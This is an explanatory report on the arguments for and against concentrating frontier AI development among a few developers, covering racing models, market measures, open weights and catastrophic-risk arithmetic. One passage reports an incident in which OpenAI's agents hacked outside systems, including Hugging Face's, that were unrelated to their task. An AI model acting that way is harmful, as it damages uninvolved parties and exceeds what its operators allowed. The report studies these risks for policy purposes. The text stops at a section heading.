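# Should Advanced AI Be in Few Hands? The Arguments for and against Concentration

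## What it means for AI to be concentrated

AI is concentrated to the degree that a small number of organisations or people build, sell and direct the most capable systems. Researchers and governments disagree about how much concentration is desirable. Some hold that a technology able to cause serious harm is safer with a few careful developers. Others answer that those few would hold power nobody had granted them, and that many independent developers would serve more kinds of people and notice more mistakes. A handful of companies already lead the field. Dario Amodei, who heads one of them, Anthropic, has called himself "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with a concentration of power that came "almost overnight, almost by accident", as Angelo (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*.

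### Why training favours few developers

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Its engineers start with a network with a vast number of adjustable values, called weights. Computers run text and other data through the network and adjust the weights slightly after each batch to improve its predictions. Through further training, the developer turns the network into an assistant that follows instructions, and determines much of what it will refuse to do. Most frontier developers then keep the weights on servers they own or rent, and sell access to the model through an app or an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to it.

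Other developers publish the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download such an open-weight model, run it and retrain it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Publishing the weights alone does not make a model open source, because the standard definition also requires an account of the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which included one. People who download these models can alter them, but without that information and a great deal of money they would struggle to build a successor.

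The money goes mainly on computing power, or compute. At Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, compute costs more than everything else combined, including salaries and marketing, according to *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Compute for training frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion before it opens.

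Costs like these favour large firms because they are largely fixed. A developer pays for training before the model has any customers, and pays the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. A firm with more users has a lower training cost per user and can afford a larger training run next time, while rivals that train similar models each pay about as much for training. Korinek and Vipra (2025), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, conclude that such economies of scale and scope may push the market towards fewer firms. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, also points to scarce chips and skills, and to the data that a firm with many users collects and can feed back into its models.

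Much of the hardware belongs to companies larger than the best-known developers. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute from these firms and other cloud providers. This makes entry harder but doesn't prevent it. Epoch AI also estimates that the best-funded frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a newcomer with enough money could in principle rent some of the rest.

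### Development, provision and control

People who argue about concentration often mean different things by it. Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”* describes three kinds. Concentration of development is high when few organisations make the most capable models. Concentration of provision is high when few organisations run the models and sell access to them. Concentration of control is high when few people decide what AI systems do and refuse to do.

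These can come apart. The Chinese company Moonshot trains the Kimi models and publishes their weights. One firm made Kimi K3.1 Pro, but any cloud company with enough chips can host it, and each customer can set it to work on a different task or retrain it for a different purpose. Development of that model sits with a single firm while provision and control can spread widely. Barnett wants the distinction partly because of a particular fear, that all powerful AI systems might come to act as one agent with one bad goal. That outcome needs unity of control, he argues, and a small number of developers does not by itself supply it. (It may supply some of it. A million copies of one model, working for a million users, still share whatever faults their common training left in them.)

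A reader objected that the three kinds form a chain of dependence, because whoever holds the models and the machines can cut everybody else off. The reader expected this to happen during a "takeoff", a period of very rapid AI progress. Barnett answered by pointing to rented servers. Amazon has final control over its machines, but it depends on its customers' payments and could not use all that capacity itself, so it lets customers run more or less what they like. Contracts and law could protect users further, much as they protect a bank's account holders from the bank. If a developer did seize control of every model it hosts, Barnett would say that observers had misjudged who held control all along.

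That last step preserves the definitions but concedes most of what matters in practice to the objector. The server analogy holds only as long as the provider has no better use for its machines than renting them out, and a developer whose models could do research or run businesses on its behalf might have a better use. Users of a closed model choose their tasks, but the developer decides what the model will refuse to do for all of them. So it seems wise to ask of any arrangement both who directs the systems now and who could later take that control away.

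### Measuring concentration

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. To compute it, take each firm's market share in per cent, square it, and add up the squares. For four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

If the two largest merge, the shares become 70, 20 and 10:

70² + 20² + 10² = 4,900 + 400 + 100 = 5,400

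The rise of 2,400 is twice the product of the merging shares (2 × 40 × 30), because (a + b)² exceeds a² + b² by 2ab. A market with a single firm scores 10,000. The US Justice Department's *Guideline 1*, which sets out how officials judge mergers, defines a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Officials presume that a merger harms competition if it adds more than 100 points and leaves the market above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which falls from 3.3 to 1.9 in the example.

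For AI, the index depends heavily on which companies are counted and what their shares measure. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, computed or collected the index for many layers of the industry, from models down to minerals. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) has a separate series for language-model services, in which the index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026 as OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%.

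| What the shares measure | Period | HHI | Equal-sized equivalent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models released, by developer | 2025 | about 490 | 20.4 | Akimitsu |
| Model use on OpenRouter, by provider | July 2026 | about 1,150 | 8.7 | Akimitsu |
| Language-model services, by firm | early 2026 | 2,086 | 4.8 | *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* |
| Frontier models released, by country | January to July 2026 | about 5,539 | 1.8 | Akimitsu |
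| Advanced chip packaging, by firm | 2025 | 8,100 | 1.2 | Akimitsu |

This table could support the view that AI is a fragmented business or that it is close to a monopoly, and some of its figures are less reliable than others. OpenRouter is a single platform that routes requests to many companies' models, so its figures leave out customers who deal with OpenAI directly. A count of releases gives a minor model the same weight as the best in the world. The country figure is based on only 23 models. The labels also depend on which threshold is used. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* calls 2,086 "moderately concentrated", which fits the threshold for high concentration of 2,500 that US agencies adopted in 2010 but not the 1,800 they use now.

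Market shares measure sales, so they also omit models that developers keep for their own use. A company could have a year's lead over the rest of the world and still look like a middling competitor. Shares among model makers also don't show whether those makers depend on the same supplier. Nine rivals of equal size would look healthy on the index even if one company, TSMC, packaged nearly all their chips.

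The OECD finds good data on market shares hard to get, so it looks instead at which developers offer the best performance for a given price. Their number rose from two to eight over three years, and a developer typically stays in the group for only a few months. The OECD describes the market as "highly oligopolistic" and its leadership as highly contested. These descriptions are compatible because there are few leaders at any one time, but which developers lead changes often.

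### The market in late 2026

At the start of December 2026, the best publicly available models came from a few American companies, with Chinese open-weight models some months behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) compared scores on a combined index of benchmark tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 337, which an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that the leading labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, in which case the true gap is wider.

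The size of the gap depends on the measure. On Epoch AI's capability index, open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found a lag of six to seven months in hacking and other cyber skills. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. The private tests are probably the better guide to ability on unfamiliar work.

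Revenue is much more lopsided than capability. Epoch AI (2026) estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning at a rate of $105 billion a year by August 2026. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much. Usage can favor other developers. In August, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight, according to Mozilla. Price explains a good part of this. Mozilla's technology chief told the news site Axios that cheaper models are capable enough for routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026).

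### The arrangements compared

AI development can be concentrated to different degrees. The least concentrated arrangement is open diffusion, in which developers publish the weights of capable models and anyone may run or change them. In a competitive market, many firms train models and sell access under ordinary law, but may keep the weights private. A government could instead license a few firms, inspect them and bar others from developing frontier models. It could go further and combine the work into one national project, run by the government or by a company it puts in charge. Several governments could also set up an international project that no single state controls. The market in late 2026 combines competition among a few firms at the frontier with open diffusion of models that are a few months behind.

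Each of these leaves room for variation in provision and control. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, considers merging the West's efforts to build AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It suggests that even a single project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell access to them. Development would then be as concentrated as possible, while many companies still provided the technology. Forethought doubts that a promise to do this would hold, because the project could reverse its own policy more easily than it could ignore a competitor.

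People also judge these arrangements by two standards. The first is results, such as disasters avoided, prosperity and the quality of the future. The second is legitimacy, meaning who is entitled to make decisions that bind everyone else. Forethought appeals to both when it objects that concentrated power is unfair to the many who lose influence and makes humanity less likely to explore different kinds of future. Better results would answer only the second objection. A developer that governs its AI wisely but never asks anyone's permission does well by results, but a person who cares about consent still has a grievance. How serious that grievance is depends on one's theory of legitimacy. An elected body that regulates AI clumsily may be entitled to decide but still get poor results.

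This report examines the claim that a few safe, well-run developers would be better than many. The strongest argument for it starts from the possibility that some AI systems could do irreparable harm. If so, the world's safety depends on the least careful developer able to build such a system, and one reckless firm could cause that harm even if ten others were careful. With only a few developers, a government could choose them for their competence and inspect each one closely. Each developer would have fewer rivals to compete with, and there would be fewer sets of model weights to protect. The public could keep the benefits, because a few developers can serve billions of users, who would still decide what to use the models for. One can accept this argument without admiring monopoly or trusting companies in general.

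If defenders of the claim simply assume that the developers are "safe" and "well-run", the claim is close to true by definition, and it gives no reason to prefer a few safe developers to many safe ones. For the claim to guide an actual choice, they have to show that having only a few developers makes them safer, or at least makes safe ones easier to identify and keep safe. They also have to say what happens if the choice turns out to be wrong.

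## Whether fewer developers would take fewer risks

The main reason to expect fewer developers to be safer is that they might race less. Developers race when each gives up some safety to avoid falling behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short mathematical model of this problem, which later researchers have extended, borrowed from and disputed.

### The racing model

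In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's own safety level.

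A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is large, the difference in capability between teams is usually greater than what a team could gain by dropping its precautions.

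Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams are then in the same position, and the task is to find a level of safety that no team would want to abandon if all the others had chosen it (a Nash equilibrium). A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it on average and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain is εse/μ. The drawback is that its AI becomes slightly more dangerous. That matters only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n. At the equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

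se/μ = 1/n, and so s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

In this model, the number of teams affects only the expected loss from cutting corners, not the gain. An extra rival lowers that loss because each team becomes less likely to win, and so less likely to be the one whose carelessness matters.

If μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams each choose s = 2/2 = 1, and there is no risk of disaster. Five teams each choose s = 2/5, and the risk is 60%. However, n and e appear only as a product, so making teams less hostile works as well as removing some of them. Five teams with an enmity of 0.4 are as safe as two with an enmity of 1.

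If every team instead knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win. The leader can prevent this by choosing s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e. Adding teams raises the risk because the top two tend to be closer in capability. With μ = 2, the average lead is 0.67 for two teams and 0.33 for five, and the risk of disaster rises from about 42% to 67%.

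In the third case, each team knows only its own capability. A team with capability x chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1, so weak teams take risks that strong ones don't need to take. The last row of the table shows that the effect of extra teams can reverse in this case.

| What each team knows | μ | e | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 2 | 1 | 0% | 60% |
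| Only its own capability | 2 | 1 | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 2 | 1 | 42% | 67% |
| Only its own capability | 1 | 0.5 | 56% | 72% |
| Only its own capability | 4 | 0.5 | 4.7% | 4.0% |

Armstrong and colleagues explain the reversal by pointing out that the most capable team wins, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. However, extra rivals also raise the capability below which a team cuts corners, in this example from 1.5 with two teams to 3 with five. At μ = 4, the winner cuts corners 24% of the time with five teams and 14% of the time with two. But when the winner of five cuts corners, it is usually only slightly below the threshold, so it gives up a sixth of its safety on average, compared with a third for the winner of two. This smaller loss more than makes up for the higher frequency.

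This exception adds little to the case for many developers. With e = 0.5, five teams become safer than two only once μ passes about 3.8, when the risk is about 5% for both. Where the danger is large in the model, fewer teams are safer whatever they know about each other. Even two may be too many, since two well-informed and hostile teams run a 42% risk in the model.

### What the model leaves out

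The only downside of safety in this model is lost speed, so a team without rivals would choose complete safety. A real monopolist could still skimp on safety to save money or to start earning sooner. The model also assumes that a disaster hurts every team equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) states explicitly. It leaves out regulators who might set a minimum standard, customers who might leave a careless developer, and the possibility that two teams make the same mistake. It also ends when the winner's AI works or fails, so a winner who used a perfectly obedient AI to seize power would count as a complete success.

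*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each decide whether to release a technology now or test it first, without knowing whether it is safe. A firm that releases an unsafe technology is legally liable for only part of the harm. The first to release gains a larger share of the market. Competition can then push both firms to release early even though they would earn more in total by waiting.

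Such a race is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar. A head start is most valuable if both products turn out to be safe, and two similar products are more likely to both be safe. Competition can also slow firms down, because one may wait for its rival to discover whether a shared technology is dangerous.

Choi and colleagues also consider a monopolist, which ignores the harm it doesn't have to pay for but also ignores the benefits its customers enjoy beyond what they pay. Its timing is right only if the ratio of unpaid harm to liability equals the ratio of customers' benefit to profit. If a disaster would cost 100 and the firm would pay 10, the first ratio is 90/10 = 9. If customers gain only as much as the firm does, the second ratio is 1, and the monopolist is too willing to take the risk. No firm could pay for a catastrophe in full, so removing a firm's rivals wouldn't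 by itself make it careful enough.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the industry's resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources can make the outcome safer when there are few firms, because some of those resources go to safety, but it makes the outcome more dangerous when there are many.

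### Removing competitors or restraining them

A race can also slow down because the competitors all follow the same rule. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares this with reducing their number. Each lab in Gan's model chooses how much of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. Faster research improves its chance of a commercial prize but adds to a risk of catastrophe that all labs share. Gan then asks how much an extra month of delay would have to reduce the total hazard before a lab would accept it:

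required reduction = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly rate at which they discount future earnings, π is the prize's share of the industry's final value, and κ measures how much an earlier arrival improves a lab's odds of winning the prize. The first term grows with N because each lab counts only its own share of the harm. The second grows because there are more rivals to take the prize from. π shrinks somewhat as labs are added, but not by enough to reverse this. With three labs, the reduction in risk required for a lab to accept delay is 8.3% a month. If the labs had to move together, none could gain on the others and each would share in the full reduction in risk, so they would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only r, or 0.25%.

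Gan applies this to a "takeoff" that starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

| Arrangement in Gan's model | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs racing | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule, at most a year's delay | 30 months | 47% |
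| Common rule, no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

These percentages are illustrative. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the value of κ that makes three labs race as fast as they do in that scenario. If the starting risk is 25% instead, a common rule reduces it to 3.8%. If the starting risk is below about 12%, no value of κ reproduces the scenario's speed, and Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5 to 10%. Readers who agree with those researchers have less reason to rely on this model.

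The ranking is more useful than the numbers. Going from three labs to two helps nearly as much as a common rule that allows a year's delay, but a stricter common rule would help far more, however many labs there are. Three firms could probably agree on a speed limit, and check that the others were keeping to it, more easily than thirty could. Having few developers would then help mainly by making an agreement easier, and much of the benefit would be lost without one.

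One careful developer can't replace the agreement. If one of Gan's three labs almost stops its research, the other two cut theirs from 50% of compute to 35%, and the risk falls only to 57%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that if one developer made a believable commitment to slow down, its rivals would slow down too. In Gan's model, the rivals' response depends on the size of the prize, and if it is small enough, they might speed up.

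Gan also finds that racing would disappear if every lab published all its capability research immediately, since nobody could get ahead. This counts against the view that only concentration can stop a race. But in practice, developers publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Gan also defines catastrophe as a loss of control over AI, so the model leaves out any harm that people might do with the published methods.

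### Whether developers should see each other's progress

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. That result probably depends on their teams choosing a level of safety only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. The firms race when the risk of disaster is low and hold back when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

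In this model, secrecy makes racing worse because a firm that breaks an understanding can build a larger lead before its rival finds out and responds. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite. Frontier developers release models every few months and watch each other closely, so the repeated game seems to fit them better.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. Their choices depended on what their opponent had just done, which supports the idea that rivals respond to each other. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, which fits the prediction that weak teams gamble. If this holds for companies, the developer to worry about most may be one that has recently fallen behind the leaders.

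### Races to the top

Competition can also make developers safer. Forethought points out that rivals have reasons to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research to look responsible. They also have a reason to build safer products, as long as customers want them and can tell the difference. A single developer would not face these pressures.

Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and says it works partly through hiring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says that once a few have done so, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. Amodei has a stake in this theory, because it is also his justification for running a frontier developer while warning about the technology's dangers.

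The pressure from customers depends on what they can see. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes a chance that the public finds out about a developer's carelessness, in which case nobody adopts its products. Real customers will notice a model that leaks their data or deletes their files, but they are much less likely to notice that a developer skipped a test for a rare, disastrous behaviour. Even a customer who did notice would gain little by paying extra to reduce a risk shared with the whole world. So customers probably do most to reduce everyday faults and least to prevent the disasters that make people want fewer developers.

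Another difficulty, which Amodei acknowledges, is that leading the field helps a company raise standards but also makes the whole field move faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is drawing its rivals into a race to move faster as well as a race to raise standards. He argues that a company could raise standards from second place, and that Anthropic's own standards are still far too low. Amodei agrees that the strategy works from second place, but thinks it works less well there. Nobody has shown whether a company's lead does more to raise standards or to speed up the field.

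### What rivalry has done to safety commitments

Some developers' safety commitments now depend on how careful their rivals are, as the racing models would lead one to expect. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, which describes its tests and safeguards for dangerous capabilities. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. An article in Lawfare describes a commitment in the opposite direction, from a market-leading developer that expects to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably do so too.

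In 2026, standards rose after an accident. OpenAI's AI agents attacked systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said developers might have to "pace" AI to give society time to prepare.

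In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the whole industry to slow down, citing this incident and AI's growing role in building its successors. Anthropic also committed, without waiting for others, to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) noted that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the proposal. About two weeks later, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for each company to have internal controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board committee.

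This sequence partly resembles a race to the top, since one company adopted a practice and an industry accord soon asked for something similar, but the accident came first. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The executives may have feared falling behind, though carelessness or disagreement with the warnings could also explain their decision.

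The accord does little about racing itself. It is voluntary, like the government framework for frontier models that Nolan (2026) reported in August in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, and it has no penalties or speed limit. Gan estimates that if the accord persuaded every lab to use 25% of its compute for safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. The labs would offset some of the added safety by doing research faster. If they used the same share of compute for safety under a common speed limit, the risk would be about 4%.

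Developers that wanted to agree on a speed limit for AI development would have to consider competition law. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that the threat of antitrust action may discourage even joint testing and sharing safety information. Amodei expects some forms of coordination to need government support for legal reasons. This complicates the claim that a few developers could restrain themselves by agreement, because rules against collusion exist to stop a few large firms from agreeing to hold back.

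All these events took place in a field that already had few leaders. Karpf describes it as "a handful of unencumbered tech companies in an outright race". The record of 2025 and 2026 is therefore good evidence that having few developers doesn't prevent racing, but we can't infer from it whether thirty frontier developers would have behaved worse than five.

### The evidence from banks

Economists have debated a similar question about banks for decades, with much more data than there is on AI developers. Keeley (1990) studied American banks after deregulation had exposed them to more competition. While the law limited competition, a bank licence was valuable, and owners had a reason to be careful because a bank that failed would lose it. More competition made the licence less valuable and taking risks more attractive, especially since deposit insurance would cover much of the loss. Keeley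 found that banks with more market power held more capital relative to their assets. They also paid lower interest on large uninsured deposits, a sign that depositors thought them less likely to fail.

Boyd and De Nicolò (2005) replied that this reasoning leaves out the borrowers. A bank with market power charges more for its loans. Businesses that have to repay more choose riskier projects in the hope of higher returns, and more of them go bankrupt. In Boyd and De Nicolò's model, banks therefore become more likely to fail as their market becomes more concentrated. Their argument is theoretical, so it doesn't refute Keeley's data, but it shows how a rule that makes banks more cautious in one respect could lead their customers to take more risks.

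Keeley's argument partly applies to AI. A developer with secure profits has more to lose from a scandal or a lawsuit than one that is running out of money. The parallel is weaker for the worst disasters. A careful bank can often survive the failure of a reckless one, but a careful developer might not survive a catastrophe that a reckless rival caused, so caution does less to protect its future profits. Boyd and De Nicolò's point may also apply to AI. If a dominant developer charged high prices, some customers might switch to cheaper models with weaker safeguards, or spend less on supervising the models they use. This is speculation, but it suggests that the behavior of the largest firms is not enough to judge a concentrated market.

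### Merging the West's projects and the race with China

A single Western developer would still have rivals in China. According to Forethought, merging the West's AGI projects would remove most of the racing between Western companies, although teams within the merged project might still compete. Regulation could reduce some of that racing without a merger.

Merging Western AI projects could either ease or worsen the race with China. A merged project could pool the West's chips, progress faster and build up a longer lead. With no rival close behind, it could then pause during the most dangerous stage, between roughly human-level AI and AI far beyond it, when Forethought thinks safety work would be especially valuable.

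But China might respond by merging its own projects, and might do so more efficiently. It might also try harder to steal the West's models, or blockade Taiwan to interrupt the supply of chips. The merged project could lose time to bureaucracy and produce fewer new ideas. A government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China might also find a pause hard to defend, even with a comfortable lead. Forethought thinks the race would probably intensify, which is one reason it leans against a merger.

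In the racing model, when everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety is Δ/e, its lead divided by enmity. A merger might increase the lead, but a national project with the declared aim of beating China might increase enmity as well. If both doubled, the leader's safety would stay the same.

The lead of about three months that Raschka's comparison suggests would also be too short for a long pause. Amodei thinks an extra year or two for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend, could greatly reduce the risk. To pause for that long, a merged project would have to extend its lead several times over or persuade China to slow down too.

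*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues for persuasion, on the grounds that racing raises the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and that the winner might not gain a decisive advantage anyway. Cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, could protect each side from domination by the other at a lower risk. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in two countries' own interests. It says more players would probably make a moratorium harder to sustain, but it takes this from Armstrong and colleagues' model, so it isn't separate evidence that having fewer players is safer.

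*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race between the US and China would leave less time for safety research and discourage the two countries from doing it together. Officials who thought losing the race was unacceptable might come to accept a 10% or higher risk of losing control of AI. In the autumn of 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Without an agreement, a merged Western project could set its own pace, but how long it could safely wait would depend largely on China.

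## Whether dangerous capabilities are safer with few holders

A developer under no pressure to hurry could still lose a dangerous model to thieves, or sell access to someone who used it to do harm. Each additional organisation that holds such a model adds staff who might make a mistake, leak the weights or misuse the model themselves. These risks are a reason to want few developers even if competition has no effect on how carefully they work.

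Publishing a model's weights is the extreme case, because it puts no limit on the number of holders. A company that sells access can watch for suspicious requests, close accounts and repair a fault for all its users at once. It can do none of this for copies that other people run on their own machines. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) concludes that publishing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Supporters of open weights mostly accept this. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from companies to American policymakers, concedes that modified versions are hard to trace but argues that wide access is worth the risk, partly because it also helps people defend themselves.

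### OpenAI's founding argument

OpenAI made a similar case when Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded it as a non-profit in December 2015. They said they wanted to spread AI as broadly and evenly as possible. Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that the best protection against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group would have overwhelming power. Altman compared this to society, where he said most people are good and together they contain the few who aren't.

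The blogger Scott Alexander replied within days, in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), that the comparison works only if many AI systems reach similar abilities at about the same time. If one system improved very quickly, the others could not restrain it. Alexander worried less about villains than about careless people, who could use published research to build a powerful AI without first working out how to control it.

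OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, found this at least partly persuasive. In a January 2016 email to Musk, which OpenAI published eight years later, Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building AI. He explained that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from the results. By then OpenAI's leaders were already distinguishing between sharing AI's benefits widely and sharing AI itself widely, which had been much the same thing in the founding argument.

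In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom further distinguished publishing safety methods, which seemed good in both the short and the long run, from publishing code and capability research, which could bring competitors closer together and leave the leader less time for precautions. In 2019 OpenAI withheld its largest GPT-2 language model for nine months over fears of misuse, then released it after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The episode shows that a developer can overestimate a danger, but GPT-2 was weak by current standards, so it is little evidence of whether today's models are dangerous.

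### Draws from an urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, but Bostrom thinks this may be luck, and nobody can put a ball back. He hypothesises that at some level of technology, devastation becomes almost certain unless the world gets much better at stopping individuals and states from doing dangerous things.

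Some people who want few AGI projects point out that any project may produce an AI that doesn't do what its developers intend. If one such failure is enough for a catastrophe, they argue, the world should run as few projects as possible and inspect each one closely. Racing makes each project more dangerous, but more projects would mean more chances of failure even if nobody raced.

Suppose each project has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the projects fail independently, all n of them avoid one with probability 0.95ⁿ, so the total risk is:

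1 − 0.95ⁿ

With three projects, the risk that at least one fails is 1 − 0.857, or about 14%, and with ten it is about 40%. If failures are perfectly correlated, either every project fails or none does, so the risk stays at 5% regardless of the number of projects. The middle column below assumes that half of each project's risk comes from a flaw they all share.

| Projects | Independent failures | Half the risk shared | Perfectly correlated failures |
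|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 10% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 25% | 5% |

Which column fits AI best depends on what goes wrong. Developers train similar networks on similar data and read the same research, so a flaw in the usual training methods would probably affect most of their models. For AI that doesn't do what its developers intend, the most realistic figures therefore seem to lie between the middle and right-hand columns. Leaks, thefts and reckless decisions depend more on each company's staff and management, so the independent figures fit them better and the case for few holders is stronger.

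The argument for few holders is strongest for open weights, because even a tiny risk per holder adds up. If 10,000 people download a model and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster with it, the chance that at least one of them does is 63%. A closed model may have far more users, but its developer can try to stop them from misusing it.

The calculation can mislead in two ways. First, it counts projects, but a single project takes a new risk each time it trains a more capable model. A merged project that rushed to train ten models might be no safer than ten projects that trained one each. Second, it keeps the risk per project fixed. A project that replaced three independent ones would have to be almost three times as dangerous as each of them to cancel the benefit. This is possible if it lost the scrutiny that rivals provide.

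A more important assumption of the urn argument is that one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. If a well-behaved AI could contain a badly behaved one, a catastrophe would happen only if every project failed. With three independent projects, each with a 5% chance of failure, the chance of that is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, and each extra project would make the world safer. One careful developer might also find a reliable way to control AI and share it with the rest. But if attacking is easier than defending, having a safe AI a few months early may not help much, because it might not be able to stop a pandemic that another AI had helped to start. The urn argument therefore depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and the answer may differ between software and biology.

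### Theft and imitation

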